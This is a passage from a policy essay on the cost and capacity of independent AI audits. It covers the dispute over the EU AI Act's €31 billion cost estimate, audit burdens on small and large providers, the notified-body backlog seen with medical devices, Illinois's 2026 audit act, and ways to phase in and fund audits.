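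The Commission's staff accepted that notified bodies would protect fundamental rights better than providers' internal checks. They estimated that sending every AI system in the EU to a notified body would cost €1–3 billion by 2025, compared with about €100 million for the small group of systems that the draft Act selected.

### The dispute over €31 billion

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. The center's press release (Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*) added that a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

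The Brussels think tank CEPS, which had led the study behind the Commission's figures, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). CEPS thought Mueller had applied its estimate of compliance costs, 17% of a system's cost, to all spending on AI. The arithmetic supports this, since the higher of the two market forecasts in the Commission's assessment totals €182 billion for 2021–2025, and 17% of that is €30.9 billion.

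The 17% appears to be the sum of all five rows in the table, €29,277, as a share of €170,000, so it applies to a company that was doing none of these things already. CEPS also assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, which reduces €30.9 billion to about €3.1 billion, or about €1.3 billion with the lower market forecast. CEPS was defending its own work, but it was clearly right on this point.

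Mueller had a better case on quality management systems. CEPS estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000–330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The €400,000 seems to be the top of that range plus one year's maintenance. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system, so including it would have been "misleading". *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) also points out that the Commission excluded some of the supporting study's cost categories.

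The staff's assumption is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but much less so for a five-person company selling a CV-matching tool. The final AI Act lets the smallest companies meet part of the requirement in a simplified way. This is the cost of running a company as the Act requires, and a law could require independent audits of a tool's results without imposing that cost.

Newer evidence is mostly complaints and expectations, because the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems still haven't started. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), by the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argues for lighter rules for makers of machines and medical devices. The €31bn figure, whatever its basis, is of little use for judging costs for hiring software.

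*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews with companies and civil-society groups in September and October 2025, followed by a workshop. Its themes include high compliance costs, a disproportionate burden on small firms, too little capacity at notified bodies, avoidance of high-risk products and "calculated non-compliance". Participants also broadly supported the Act's aims, and another theme was that compliance can be a competitive advantage. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these reactions are, but they suggest that some firms would rather leave a regulated market or risk non-compliance than pay to comply.

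### A small provider and a large one

Suppose a small provider spends €170,000 developing a hiring tool and a large one spends €5 million. The table compares the Commission's highest price for a document review with an assumed €40,000 for an audit that includes testing. It also includes the cost of a new quality management system.

| Cost | Share of the small provider's development cost | Share of the large provider's |
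|---|---|---|
| Document review, €7,500 | 4.4% | 0.15% |
| Audit with testing, €40,000 | 24% | 0.8% |
| The same audit every year for five years, €200,000 | 118% | 4% |
| New quality management system, €193,000–330,000 | 114–194% | 3.9–6.6% |

The large provider's tool is probably more complicated, but even an audit at three times the price would cost it only 2.4%. For the small provider, five annual audits would cost more than the product did. The cost objection is therefore weak for companies like Workday but strong for small ones, and a uniform fee would push customers towards the largest providers.

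Small providers can still do a lot of damage because software lets them reach millions of people, which is why the European Commission refused to exempt them from the AI Act. A €40,000 audit costs 40 cents per applicant if a small provider's tool grades 100,000 applicants a year, but €80 per applicant if it grades 500, which would be hard to justify every year. How often a tool is audited should therefore depend on how many people it affects, and the size of the company should matter mainly in deciding who pays.

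Some products might disappear from the market, which isn't always a loss. The Commission gave the example of recruitment software that is profitable only if its provider doesn't have to stop it discriminating against women, and accepted that the right to equal treatment should prevail in that case. But it would be a loss if a fair tool disappeared because its maker couldn't afford the audit, and a fee that ignores company size would remove both kinds of product.

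### How a medium-risk tier multiplies the work

Suppose a country has 10,000 AI systems in use. If 10% are high-risk, as CEPS assumed for the EU, auditing each of them once a year takes 1,000 audits. If another 30% are medium-risk and are also audited yearly, the total rises to 4,000. The 30% is invented, because EU law has no medium-risk category and so no official estimate of its size could exist.

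The next table assumes that a full audit takes 25 working days, a light one takes five, each day costs €1,600 and each auditor has 200 days a year for audits.

| Rule | Audits a year | Auditors needed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audits of high-risk systems only | 1,000 | 125 | €40 million |
| Full audits of medium-risk systems too | 4,000 | 500 | €160 million |
| Full audits of high-risk systems, light audits of medium-risk ones | 4,000 | 200 | €64 million |
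| Full audits of high-risk systems and a random fifth of medium-risk ones | 1,600 | 200 | €64 million |

Treating both tiers alike would quadruple the cost, which is the best argument against it. The last two rules cost the same, so the choice between them depends on what each would catch.

If a full audit finds 60% of faults, auditing a random fifth of medium-risk systems each year would find 12% of their faults on average. Light audits of all of these systems would do better if they found more than 12%. They probably would for discrimination in selection rates, because comparing those rates is the cheapest part of an audit once the data exist. They would do worse on faults that take weeks to find, such as a pricing rule that overcharges people only in unusual circumstances.

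Sampling also gives providers too little reason to look for faults. With a 12% chance of detection, the hypothetical provider facing a $2 million fine would repair a known fault, but it would not pay $50,000 to search for one unless the chance of detection exceeded 35%. Light audits for everyone, with a few full audits chosen at random, therefore look better than sampling alone. The European Commission considered something similar in 2021, when it described codes of conduct for lower-risk systems with random checks, paid for by fees from participating companies.

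### Notified bodies and the medical-device queue

Outside assessment depends on having enough assessors, as well as on whether providers can afford it. No notified body can yet certify a hiring, credit or welfare system under the AI Act, so certifiers have little reason to build the capacity to do so. The Commission must consider that capacity before it extends outside assessment to these systems.

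Medical devices show what can happen when a law creates demand for audits before there are enough auditors. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, required manufacturers to get new certificates for many products already on sale. It also tightened the rules for notified bodies, the organisations that issue the certificates, and made them apply for designation again. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Most of the old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Fearing device shortages, the EU changed the law in 2023 and gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

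The comparison is imperfect because clinical evidence for a device takes far longer to assess than a hiring tool's selection rates, and some device manufacturers had applied late. But the EU had certified medical devices for decades before this queue formed, and AI auditing has no comparable history. If a law gave every hiring tool the same deadline, legislators could easily end up postponing it because employers depended on the tools, just as they postponed the device deadline because patients depended on the devices.

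### The state of the profession

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who work in AI auditing, testing, standards or training. The paper, from the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT, describes a fragmented field whose work is largely ad hoc. The interviewees broadly agreed that an auditor needs technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience in managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should certify auditors.

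Some interviewees wanted technical standards to make audits consistent, while others said standards often limit what an auditor looks at. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, since someone who audits credit models needs different knowledge from someone who audits social media. That is sensible, but it divides an already small profession. If 200 auditors were split evenly among five specialities, a regulator assigning credit audits at random would have 40 people to choose from, working at an even smaller number of firms.

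The recommendation that standards and training should show how audits support clients' business priorities is more worrying. Where no law requires an audit, auditors have to persuade companies to buy one. But auditors who learn to sell audits this way may find it harder to report bad findings when audits become compulsory.

Estimates of the auditor shortage depend on the kind of audit. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because auditors can't check work that none of them understands. Auditing a laboratory that builds the most advanced models could therefore take dozens of scarce specialists. A statistician, a software engineer and someone who knows employment law might be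 enough to audit a matching tool against specific criteria. They are much easier to find, though they would still need training.

Counting qualified people can also overstate capacity, because a test depends on computing, data, money and model access too. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied who controls these resources in 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In one exercise in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new test tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no published record shows Kenya running the models.

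In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the resources for it were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. They didn't study commercial auditors, and a bias test on a hiring tool needs little computing power, but the distinction still applies. If an audit firm can run its tests only on the audited company's server, counting its staff overstates how much independent auditing it can do.

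### Illinois creates the duty first

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 1 January 2028, developers of the most advanced AI models must hire an outside auditor every year if their yearly revenue is more than $500 million. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety requirements, including its own published plan for preventing catastrophes. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The developer must then publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. These requirements don't cover hiring or credit.

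In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out that the Act creates no licence, register or disciplinary board for these auditors. It requires only that they have "demonstrated competence" and follow accepted auditing standards. They think accounting firms lack experience with advanced models, while specialist testing laboratories lack experience with formal audits and often do research with the developers. They say the Act forbids auditors with such relationships, but its text bars only financial interests, so an unpaid research partner might qualify. Both authors help run an AI assurance company, which could profit from the profession they call for.

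They also answer the objection with two historical examples. An investigator founded Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, at a time when buildings were burning down and manufacturers insisted that their goods were safe. The US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 likewise shaped the auditing profession that companies now rely on. These examples show that a profession can develop in response to a need, but the authors chose cases that succeeded.

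Trade groups including NetChoice opposed the Illinois requirement as premature, because there were no certified auditors, audit methods or settled safety standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the audit is modest because it checks whether a developer follows its own plan. It concedes that some developers' plans are too vague for anyone to audit.

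Almost 18 months is probably enough time to find auditors in Illinois, because the Act covers so few companies that a handful of teams could audit them all. Illinois is therefore a poor test of whether the profession could grow enough to audit thousands of hiring tools. The Act does show that legislators can set a date for audits before auditors exist, and the first reports will show what "demonstrated competence" means in practice. California's register of AI auditors won't become compulsory until a year after the Illinois audits begin.

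### Making the duty affordable

Phasing in the duty would avoid a queue like the one for medical devices. Suppose the country in the earlier example starts with 50 qualified auditors and the number grows by half each year. In the first year they could do 400 full audits, so the law could first cover the 400 high-risk systems that affect the most people. By the fourth year there would be about 169 auditors, enough to audit all 1,000 high-risk systems. By the fifth there would be about 253, enough to add light audits of every medium-risk system.

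Growth of 50% a year is optimistic, and auditors won't train for work that a legislature might cancel. The law should therefore set in advance the order in which groups must be audited, and let the regulator delay a later group only if the regulator publishes figures showing a shortage of auditors. Providers that apply on time should be able to keep selling while they wait, unless there is evidence of serious harm. The EU did something similar for medical devices in 2023, giving extra time only to manufacturers that had applied by a set date.

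This would also address most of the complaint about delay. A provider selling €20,000 of software a month would lose €30,000 in sales if it had to wait six weeks for an audit, nearly as much as the audit costs. An auditor can't measure how a tool affects real applicants until it is in use. For most hiring and pricing tools, a short test with invented applicants before launch and a full audit during the first year would protect people nearly as well as a full audit before launch. A system that could cut off someone's only income should still have a full audit before launch.

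Shared tools could make each audit cheaper. If a public body spent €500,000 on matched test CVs and software for comparing selection rates, and auditors used them in 1,000 audits, they would cost €500 per audit. Providers might train their systems to do well on the test CVs, so the public body would need to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly. A mistake in the shared software would affect every audit that used it, which is a good reason to publish the code.

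Public funding matters most for small providers. The European Commission planned to support them with free advice and access to publicly funded test facilities, and to make notified bodies consider the needs of small firms when setting fees. It admitted that these measures wouldn't fully offset their costs. A levy on sales would cover more. If providers of high-risk systems sold €8 billion of software a year, a levy of 0.5% would raise the €40 million needed for 1,000 full audits. A small provider with €300,000 in sales would pay €1,500, while a provider with €200 million would pay €1 million.

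The large provider would then pay for 25 audits and might reasonably object. A cap on the levy, with taxpayers covering the rest, would be fairer if the country wants small companies to stay in the market. The levy would also supply a common fund like the one that worked in Gujarat.
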